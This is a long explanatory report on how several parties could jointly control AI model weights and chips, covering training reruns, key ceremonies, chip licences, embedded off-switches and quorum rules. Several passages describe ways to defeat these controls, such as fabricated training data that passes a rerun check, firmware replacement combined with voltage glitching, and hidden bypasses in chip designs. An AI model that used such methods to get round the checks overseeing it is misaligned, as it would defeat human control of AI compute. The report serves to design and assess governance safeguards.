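Custodians can test how the developer made the weights by repeating some of the training. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2, and predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. For an input of 3 whose correct answer is 9, it predicts 6, which is 3 too low. Training multiplies the error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and moves the weight by the result:

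3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the new weight is 2.9.

Anyone who has the old weight, the example and the step size can repeat this. If the developer claimed that the step ended at 3.5, the check would fail.

Repeating an entire real run would take as much computing as the original, so the checkers would repeat a sample. The developer first hands over the hashes of all its checkpoints, so that it cannot alter them later without being detected. The checkers then pick some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, obtain the code and data for those, rerun them and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, checking 60 would take 6 per cent of the original computing and expose at least one false interval with a probability of about 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or a little over 95 per cent. If the developer had falsified only one interval, perhaps to include a small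 amount of forbidden training, the chance of catching it would be 6 per cent.

An honest rerun of the training may not produce exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the rounding errors change when thousands of chips add numbers in a slightly different order. Checkers therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which gives a dishonest developer a little room to cheat.

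Worse, a developer can design the data to make a false record pass. In the one-weight example, a developer could pass off a weight of 3.5 by inventing a training example with an input of 3 and an answer of 11. The model's prediction of 6 would be 5 too low, the step would be 5 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the rerun would end at exactly 3.5. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for this kind of trick among the open research problems.

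Rerunning an interval also requires a readable checkpoint, whereas the witnesses at a key ceremony never need a copy of the key. Baker and colleagues sensibly propose small "trusted clusters" that the parties would guard together, but each cluster is another place from which someone could copy the weights.

### Accounting for every chip

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, studied how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

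With sensors, inspectors could estimate from a data centre's power use how much computing its chips did, then compare the total with the work that the operator declared. A large gap would suggest a hidden training run. To do this well, inspectors need to predict how efficiently a given program runs on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem. If the estimate for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations were off by 3 per cent, the error would equal three and a half days of the whole cluster's work.

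Even perfect accounting would miss a theft of the weights, because copying a file takes almost no arithmetic and would barely move the power meter. Baker and colleagues aim to confirm that declared models came from the declared process, that test results are genuine, that known data centres have no unexplained work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. None of these four goals concerns whether a second copy of a model exists.

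| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of a checkpoint | This is the file the custodians signed for | How the developer made it, and any copies |
| Rerun of randomly chosen intervals | The weights probably came from the declared code and data | Rare or well-designed fakes, and any copies |
| Accounting for chip use | The site probably had no large undeclared training run | Small runs, and any copies |
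| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes, that a person made a copy | Copies that nobody saw or reported |

Only the people in the last row are likely to reveal a copy, because a technician might see a colleague leave with a drive. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready, though their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. They are optimistic about the technical methods in the long run but expect that cheats could get round them until research advances substantially. Their paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

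The custodians' best option may be to have the training program encrypt every checkpoint before saving it, with the key in an HSM they jointly control. The weights would then be readable only in the memory of the chips doing the training. The custodians could worry much less about the 2,784 files, but they would have to trust the program and the chips.

### Changing the root key

Wessels, of Verisign, and Arends, of ICANN, describe how slowly the internet can adopt a new ICANN key. ICANN planned its first key change for October 2017. Shortly beforehand, resolvers (the programs that look up names and check the signatures) had gained a way to report which keys they trusted. Some reported keys that had never existed in the root zone, and others seemed not to have picked up the new one. ICANN postponed the change while it investigated, then completed it in October 2018.

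The next change was due three years later, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. ICANN lost little by abandoning the 2023 key, whose HSMs were going out of support, because that key had never signed the root zone.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | PTI creates the replacement key and copies it at its ceremonies |
| January 2025 | The new public key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | The 30-day waiting period ends and resolvers start to trust the key |
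| 11 October 2026, 14:00 UTC | The new key takes over the signing |
| 15 October 2026 | ICANN announces that the change went as planned |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |

Most resolvers learn a new key automatically. When a resolver sees an unfamiliar key in a list signed by the key it already trusts, it starts a timer and accepts the new key only after seeing it for 30 days. Someone who stole the old key could sign a list containing a key of their own, but they would have to keep feeding that list to the resolver for a month without anyone noticing before it accepted their key.

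About 500 days after the new key was published, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys had it, though this sample may not represent the whole internet. From 11 October, any checking resolver without the new key would fail to look up names. According to JPRS, ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems when it announced that the change was complete.

The old key remains valid until it is revoked, so the change takes two years from publication to withdrawal. Even then, some resolvers will keep the old key. About 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key in their settings in July 2026, seven years after ICANN revoked it. Someone with a secret copy of that key could presumably still get them to accept false data, which is a good reason to destroy old keys as well as revoke them.

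### Revocation without recall

A developer whose model leaks can train another one, but the stolen copy still works as well as it did before. The thief doesn't need anyone else to accept the model, so the developer has nothing to revoke. Withdrawing the model from the developer's own customers doesn't stop the thief from using it.

A stolen copy of the weights loses some value as better models appear. This helps a company worried about competitors, because a two-year-old model may not sell. It helps much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2030.

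Changing the key that encrypts the weights doesn't recall stolen copies either. It protects only against people who don't already have the old encrypted file. As a toy example, suppose a developer encrypts a weight by adding a key and taking the remainder after division by 11. A weight of 7 and a key of 5 add to 12, so the encrypted value is 1. If the developer changes the key to 9, the encrypted value becomes 5. A thief who saved the 1 and later finds the old key can still compute 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 7 in this arithmetic.

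Custodians can, however, replace their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is 7 and the holders have 10, 2 and 5. They agree to add 5 times each holder's number to that holder's share and keep the remainder after dividing by 11. Holder 1's share becomes 4 (from 10 + 5 = 15), holder 2's becomes 1 (from 2 + 10 = 12), and holder 3's becomes 9 (from 5 + 15 = 20). Holders 1 and 2 still recover the secret, since 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But someone who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would get 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which leaves 8. In practice, each holder contributes a random part of the added amount so that nobody knows all of it.

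A group can drop a member it no longer trusts by issuing new shares of the same key to the remaining members. This works for a signing key and for a decryption key that protects weights. The remaining members have to delete their old shares, though. If enough of them secretly keep theirs, the old quorum can still rebuild the key.

### What the AI companies found

Custodians may also need to replace a key if someone discovers a weakness in the mathematics behind it. AI models have begun to make such discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a newly designed signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. Neither result affected any system in use.

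On 30 November, Anthropic released more theoretical work, this time on post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both RSA keys, an older type still in common use, and the elliptic-curve keys described earlier. The US standards body NIST has therefore published replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points, being hard to solve. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that would solve some of these problems faster than known methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said it still considered the two standards among the strongest available, but had less long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use (ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security*, 2026). Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer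 at the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves (Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*).

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its warning two days later. It described the threat and urged the operators of classified and military networks to upgrade immediately. The same day, the NSA also issued the calmer joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

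The statements differ in tone because they were written for different readers. Classified networks contain information that must stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Ordinary websites are at less risk from an attack that nobody can yet carry out. Neither statement includes a claim that anyone has broken a particular algorithm. The NSA told operators to remove several methods it doesn't approve, including some that websites and software makers use widely, but as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, it didn't say those methods had failed. It also left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged.

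Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly said that their own unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind it, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). Experts had meanwhile told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

A discovery like this means more work for holders of a signing key, but not necessarily disaster. They can create a key of a different type, publish its public half, wait until the software that checks signatures has added it, and revoke the old one, as ICANN does. ICANN currently uses a 2,048-bit RSA key. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for networks that can't yet adopt the newer algorithms, though its rules don't apply to ICANN. A group that signs with FROST would need a new protocol as well as a new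 key, because FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

Encrypted weights are harder to protect than signatures, because an encrypted file has to resist decryption for as long as its contents matter, while a signature only has to resist forgery while someone still accepts the key. Someone who has the encrypted weights and today records the exchange that sends the decryption key to a server could decrypt the weights years later if the method protecting that exchange failed.

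### Keys built into chips

Some keys can't be replaced because a manufacturer has fixed them in hardware. A device often has a built-in public key, part of its root of trust, which it uses to check that the first software it runs is genuine. The NSA wants operators to prioritize these keys and the signatures on low-level software because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Buyers who choose equipment without protection against quantum computers may have to replace the hardware. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and the NSA also tells operators to identify which existing equipment they can't patch (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

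None of the agencies mentioned chip licences, but these would presumably have the same problem. Suppose every AI chip contained a fixed public key and ran only with a fresh licence signed by the matching signing key, which several institutions held jointly. If someone found a way to calculate signing keys of that type from their public keys, they could write licences for any chip without the institutions. The institutions could create a stronger key pair in an afternoon, but they couldn't put the new public key into chips already in data centres.

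A manufacturer could let the chip accept a new public key in case someone breaks the old algorithm. But whoever can authorise the new key can replace the custodians, so that decision would also need a quorum of custodians. They would have to authorise the key before anyone broke the old algorithm, because afterwards an attacker could authorise their own.

Another option is to build in two keys of different types and require both signatures on every licence, so that an attacker would have to break both. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends the same approach for organisations now changing their encryption, according to the Free Press Journal. Using two keys would take more space on the chip and more work at each licence renewal, but that seems worthwhile for hardware that may stay in service for years.

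The keys that enclaves use to prove their identity raise the same concern, since anyone who could calculate a chip maker's signing key could certify an enclave that doesn't exist. Once the owners of a key service knew about this, they could stop it by updating the service's software and refusing older chips, but they would have to give up those chips.

### Destroying a key, a device and a model

PTI destroyed two old HSMs at Ceremony 62, and IANA published a certificate confirming the destruction of their critical components. The certificate and the footage are strong evidence that nobody will use those two devices again. But the key then in service still existed on other HSMs and in encrypted backups.

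PTI can accept some uncertainty about hidden copies because it revokes a key before destroying it. Once resolvers have dropped the 2017 key, PTI can erase it at each site, and a secret copy would work only against the few resolvers that never updated. Weights cannot be revoked, so retiring them depends entirely on destroying every copy.

Deleting a terabyte file from every disk, backup and cache is hard to do and harder to prove. If custodians have encrypted every copy, they only have to destroy the decryption key. In the toy example, the encrypted value 1 could stand for any number from 0 to 10 once the key, 5, is destroyed. A real cipher uses the same short key for the whole file, so its protection depends on how many keys there are to try. With a 256-bit key, a computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Destroying the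 key also makes encrypted copies unreadable when the custodians can't find them or a thief has already taken them.

If the custodians have split the decryption key, some of them can destroy it without the others' cooperation. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if three holders destroy their shares, the two that remain are too few to reconstruct the key. Under Forethought's 6-of-9 plan, four founding states acting together could make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable, even if the other five objected. The others could protect themselves by keeping a second copy of the key, but that would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

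Witnesses can watch a holder burn the paper a share is written on, but they can't know whether the holder photographed it first. Two of the five holders couldn't rebuild the key from secret copies, but three could. Keeping the whole key in HSMs and destroying the devices on camera is more convincing, provided that the custodians have accounted for every device and backup that ever held the key.

Destroying the encryption key does not erase unencrypted copies of the weights. If an engineer had decrypted a checkpoint to investigate a fault and left it on a workstation, that copy would survive. The weights would also remain in the memory of any server running the model until someone switched the server off. A smaller model trained on the original's answers would be unaffected too.

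Encrypted copies could also become readable again if someone found a serious flaw in the cipher. AES has withstood decades of study, and Anthropic's attack in July worked only on a simplified version, so there is no sign of this happening soon. But a thief who has the encrypted file can wait, and the custodians cannot re-encrypt the thief's copy with a stronger cipher.

Custodians who expect to destroy a model therefore have to prepare before training starts. They need encrypted checkpoints from the first hour, a record of each machine that held readable weights, and a list of each device that held the decryption key. If the developer has already trained the model on ordinary servers, with readable checkpoints in shared storage, the custodians can destroy every known copy on camera and still not know whether others remain.

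## How would several parties jointly control chips?

Nobody can copy a chip, so people who share control of a computing cluster don't have to worry about hidden duplicates, but it is hard for them to stop machines in someone else's building. The usual proposal is to make each chip run only while it has a recent licence signed jointly by several governments or institutions. The signers could guard their key as carefully as ICANN guards its own. But their control also depends on each chip shutting down when they stop issuing licences, and the chip's owner may want to prevent that.

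### Licence, meter and throttle

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into a licence, a meter and a throttling mechanism. The licence is a small signed file that sets how much work a chip may do, and is separate from any export licence a company may need to ship the chip abroad. The meter, which is on the chip, counts the work, and the throttling mechanism slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

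The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory or data sent to other chips. A limit on data sent between chips would mainly restrict jobs spread over many of them, such as training a large model. A limit on clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, would act as a timer and restrict all jobs equally.

Slowing a chip is a much weaker control than stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would still do the work of 1,000 at full speed. A training run that normally takes four months would take about 33 years, but the owner could keep using a model they already had.

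Through its On Demand programme, Intel already sells licences that switch on features built into customers' processors.

### From request to renewal

The simplest published design is offline licensing, which Petrie (2024) worked out in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It needs an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, but no new hardware. Petrie's example licence allows one chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

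A licence would go through these steps:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the licensing body, along with anything the body wants to know about the owner, the location and the purpose.
2. The body writes a file containing the chip's number, a licence number and the allowance, and signs it.
3. The owner copies the file to the chip. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
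4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily change, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another stored licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The identity number prevents the owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents them from using it twice. The owner could still hoard licences in case the body stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the body could ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences.

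The system relies on expiry because an owner could easily block a command to stop by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals. With expiry, the chip stops unless it receives a new authorization, so blocking messages wouldn't keep it running.

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months, a sturdier version in six, and have the system working within a year, even on chips it had already sold. But the design has a serious weakness for shared custody, because the licensing body's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Even if five institutions held the licensing key under perfect procedures, the manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could release firmware with a different public key or with no check at all.

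An owner with physical access to the chip may not need either key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the replacement firmware without a valid signature.

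### Ten thousand small locks

A chip with thousands of separate locks would be harder to attack this way. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering tiny "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential part of it, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

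Each block has its own meter, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number used only once, and the owner passes it to the licensing body. The body signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature, adds the licence's allowance to its meter and subtracts one for every operation. When the meter is at zero, the block disables the circuit it controls.

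The public key is part of the block's wiring, so a firmware update can't replace it. Unlike an enclave, the block contains no private key to extract, so an attacker would have to alter the circuit.

The signature-checking blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking an ECDSA signature, a widely used elliptic-curve type, needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against eavesdropping on the circuit's power use. Even at five times the size, the blocks would use 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

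The number of signatures may be a bigger problem. If each block needed two licences a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Nobody could sign them ahead of time, because the blocks have to generate the nonces first. With the 2024 firmware design, the custodians could sign a quarter's weekly licences for the same cluster, about 1.3 million, in one sitting.

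Custodians could reduce the work by hashing the nonces in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represented the entire cluster. They would sign only that hash. With a billion blocks, each block would need about 30 intermediate hashes to confirm that its own nonce was included. This would make a quorum for each renewal practical again, but the blocks would need to be somewhat more complex than Petrie's.

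Because someone might find a flaw in one type of signature, Petrie recommends mixing several types of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who had recorded about 100 licences would know up to half the bits and would have to guess the remaining 25 or so in each new request. That would take about 34 million guesses, or about a year with a one-second delay between them.

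Custody of these blocks would be less like custody of a signing key. If each of 100,000 chips had 1,000 blocks, the secrets would take up 125 gigabytes, and whoever programmed the chips would have seen all the secrets.

### One processor in a sealed box

Security blocks can only allow or prevent work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG that could also restrict what kind of work a chip does. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the chip. Nobody could trigger this remotely.

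The guarantee processor could limit the size of a training run, require a safety test partway through, or allow only a specific run that several governments had signed. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure so that only other approved devices could read them. Governments that jointly controlled the chips would then also have some control over the models trained on them.

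The parties could not control some uses of the chips. For example, if a company used its chips to search software for security flaws, the guarantee processor could not detect whether the company meant to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The three designs compare as follows:

| | Firmware licence (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) | FlexHEG (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lock is | In the chip's existing firmware | In thousands of blocks across the chip | In a separate processor, sealed in with the chip |
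| Extra hardware | None | About 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors | A processor and an enclosure |
| What custodians can control | Whether the chip runs | Whether the chip runs | Whether it runs, and which jobs |
| Estimated time | Up to a year | Years, because it needs a new chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |
| Main weakness | One check to bypass, and a firmware key held by one company | Very many signatures | A single processor and enclosure to defeat |

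The FlexHEG estimate, for a version built into new chips, is one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become useless for advanced AI. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might normally tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if a regulation required it. They wanted the system ready by 2027 and describe quicker versions, such as one that replaces the component connecting a chip to the network.

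That date now looks very ambitious. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or the embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks. Nobody had yet published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic.

### Whose signatures?

Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators, or a fixed fraction of them such as two-thirds, could sign each licence. Petrie and colleagues apply the idea to governments. A chip could need approval from all of a set of governments, a majority of them, or any one of them.

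In Forethought's group of nine founding states, if any one government could approve a licence, each could keep its own chips running and none could stop another's. If all nine had to sign, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. With a majority rule, any five could keep the chips running or stop them. Petrie and colleagues favour requiring approval from several major states because that would make it harder for one powerful member to abandon an agreement or use the rules against its rivals.

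They also propose limiting what the signatories can take away. Chips without a current licence could still do some basic work, such as running small clusters or models that the governments had already approved as safe. This would make owners less exposed to political disputes. But mistakes in the basic rules would be hard to fix, because an owner who benefited from a mistake could refuse the update.

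Governments could also do without a common licensing body. Each could program its own chips to follow agreed rules for a fixed period, in a way that even it couldn't undo, and show the others signed evidence that it had done so. If one government didn't renew the commitment before it expired, the others would have some warning.

Ansari gives joint cryptographic approval of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who would sign, how they would manage the keys or what would happen if one of them didn't reply. The unsettled questions are mostly about institutions. The cryptography is much further developed, since a key that signs licences is an ordinary signing key.

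The governments could therefore create the licensing key at a witnessed ceremony, split it among themselves and require a quorum for every signature. With a threshold signature, the chip would need only one public key. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, but Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures. Threshold methods for ECDSA exist but are more complicated, because the signers must divide by a random number that none of them knows. The governments could publish every licence they signed, as ICANN publishes its logs, so that outsiders could check that no chip had received more than its share.

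### After the signature

The operators of the programs that check ICANN's signatures have no reason to disable the check, since it protects them from forged data and disabling it would harm only them and their users. A chip licence check restricts the chip's owner. An owner who disables it gains unlimited use of hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a key-signing ceremony cannot prevent that.

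Sentient's researchers faced the same problem with the permission check they planned for their models. A check built into hardware is harder to remove than one in software, but the chip's owner has years to try in private.

Theft of the licensing key would also be harder to notice than theft of ICANN's, because a forged licence would go only to a chip owner who wanted it. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only some of them.

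Destroying the key could be as harmful as stealing it. If nobody could sign licences, every chip that depended on the key would stop for good, and in designs where the public key is fixed in the hardware, the custodians couldn't switch to a new one. Petrie therefore recommends several encrypted backups in different places. Anyone who can restore a backup can also sign licences, so the custodians would need the same quorum to restore a backup as to sign a licence.

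A country that makes advanced chips can also leave the system by producing some without locks. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even a jointly signed set of rules couldn't bind such a country permanently.

### Proof against tampering, or evidence of it

Ansari rates how close each of the 20 mechanisms is to working:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough estimates from power use, on-site inspections, export controls |
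| Near term | Location checks by software, registers of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip, off-switches, remote disabling, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rival states would need most are generally the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started when the survey came out, they would be in place between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari thinks the opportunity to require them could close between about 2032 and 2036, because more countries may learn to make advanced chips and developers may learn to train models on scattered hardware. The survey's ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without an expert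 panel or new tests, so they are best treated as a rough ordering.

Ansari argues that chips should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave marks that inspectors can find when a government cheats. Designers shouldn't aim for a chip that nobody can tamper with. A company trying to avoid fees would mostly look for software flaws, which ordinary security features can address. A well-funded criminal group could attack some chips physically. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but it would struggle to do that to thousands of chips.

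The model for joint control of chips is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors use seals and cameras to detect whether countries have diverted nuclear material, but they cannot physically prevent it.

Evidence of tampering is a reasonable standard for confirming what a country has already done with its chips, but a licence is supposed to control what happens next. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction, and argue that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get round the lock. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about getting caught can break the seal and carry on. The other governments would learn that they had lost control of those chips, but would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or force to respond.

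ICANN's tamper-evident bags work partly because ICANN can abandon the key if a bag is torn. Custodians of chips have no equivalent response once the owner can run the chips without licences.

A government that makes chips could hide a way around their locks in the design, which would be easier than rewiring the chips one at a time. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to see whether they match it. Governments that import their chips would have to insist on this, since they would otherwise have to trust the country that made them.

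### A coded lock on a nuclear weapon

Governments have previously separated a dangerous object from the permission to use it. By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for NATO allies to deliver with their own aircraft and missiles. American officials worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use one without authorisation, so in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for these weapons. A weapon could then sit at an ally's air base while the American chain of command kept the code.

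Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes, and designers placed the lock deep inside so that anyone bypassing it would have to take much of the weapon apart. Security blocks similarly sit right next to circuits that the chip needs.

Locks on chips differ from locks on nuclear weapons in several ways that matter for custody. American soldiers guarded the weapons, so the lock only had to delay a thief until help arrived. A chip's lock might be the only barrier, and it would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner for years. The holders of a nuclear weapon also lose nothing by keeping it locked for nearly its entire life, whereas a chip earns money only while it runs, so its owner has a continuing reason to attack the lock.

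Permissive action links also didn't involve shared custody between countries. The United States made and owned the weapons and controlled the codes. With jointly licensed chips, a buyer would own the hardware, several governments would hold the key, and one or two countries would have made the lock.

Chips are easier to protect than warheads in one respect, because bypassing the lock on a single warhead could be catastrophic, whereas training an advanced model takes thousands of chips. Petrie aims only to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the lock can be imperfect as long as breaking it remains slow and expensive for each chip.

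### What the United States is about to require

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are, because they want to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's annual defence bill already included the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final version on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

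The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year. Tracking could use software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, which seems to rule out off-switches that nobody has built.

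Software would track chips by timing their replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To fake a location near the server, they would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in a device there.

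In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

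On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or how it would check locations. This suggests that tracking is feasible. But the software only collects data and sends it to Nvidia, so it can't stop a chip, and no group of governments shares control of the software.

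Nvidia has objected more firmly to remote disabling, saying publicly in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. Expiring licences partly address this concern, since an attacker would have no stop command to send. But an attacker could still cut off the supply of licences or destroy the key. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that gives this power to a few producers.

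Tracking could also become a kind of licensing. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that run only if they can confirm they are near a trusted server. Whoever operated the servers could shut down a particular chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest having chips accept servers run by several states, so that no single state could do this alone, and hiding each chip's identity from the server.

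## Who can stop the system, and what does waiting for a quorum cost?

When custodians of chips or models use a three-of-five rule, they have to decide what happens if three of them can't be reached. A system that needs their permission to keep running will stop when its current permission expires, while one that needs their order to stop will carry on. If they use permissions, they must also choose how long each one lasts. Short permissions let them stop a system quickly but often interrupt it by accident, while long ones cause fewer accidental interruptions but make it slower to stop.

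### Three rules with the same quorum

Suppose five institutions share control of a cluster. Under a renewal rule, the cluster runs only while three of them keep signing new permissions, as with a chip licence. Under a stop-order rule, it runs until three of them tell it to stop. Under a single-stop rule, any one of them can stop it.

| | Renewal rule | Stop-order rule | Single-stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
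| To keep it running | 3 must sign each time | Nobody has to act | All 5 must hold back |
| To stop it | 3 refuse or are absent | 3 must give the order | 1 is enough |
| To prevent a stop | 3 must sign | 3 refuse or are absent | All 5 must hold back |
| If all 5 are unreachable | It stops when the permission expires | It keeps running | It keeps running |

The renewal and stop-order rules look alike here only because a quorum and a blocking group both have three members in a 3-of-5 scheme. Forethought's plan uses a 6-of-9 quorum for decrypting weights. If the same quorum applied to the chips, four founders could stop them under a renewal rule, but six would have to agree to a stop order. For data centres, the plan is closest to a single-stop rule, because the leadership of every founding state would have access to the kill switches.

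A single-stop rule works best in an emergency. If each of the five holders has an even chance of answering the phone within ten minutes, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will answer in time, but only a 50 per cent chance that at least three will. But the rule also leads to more unjustified stops. If each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of stopping the cluster through error, malice or outside pressure, such a stop will happen in about 5 per cent of years. If a stop required three holders to act this way independently, it would happen about once in 100,000 years.

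Some proposals require a quorum only at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which several parties must sign before a frontier training run can begin. Unless the designers add another rule, those signatures would cover the following months of training, even if the signatories came to regret signing.

### How often would too few people answer?

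Suppose that each of the five holders is reachable 90 per cent of the time and that their absences are unrelated. There are ten ways for exactly three to be reachable and five ways for exactly four, so the chance of reaching at least three is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

A renewal therefore fails 0.86 per cent of the time. How much that matters depends on how often the holders have to renew.

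| Permission lasts | Accidental stops | Longest wait after the holders decide to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 75 a year | An hour |
| A day | About 3 a year | A day |
| A week | One every 2 years or so | A week |
| A quarter | One in 29 years | Three months |

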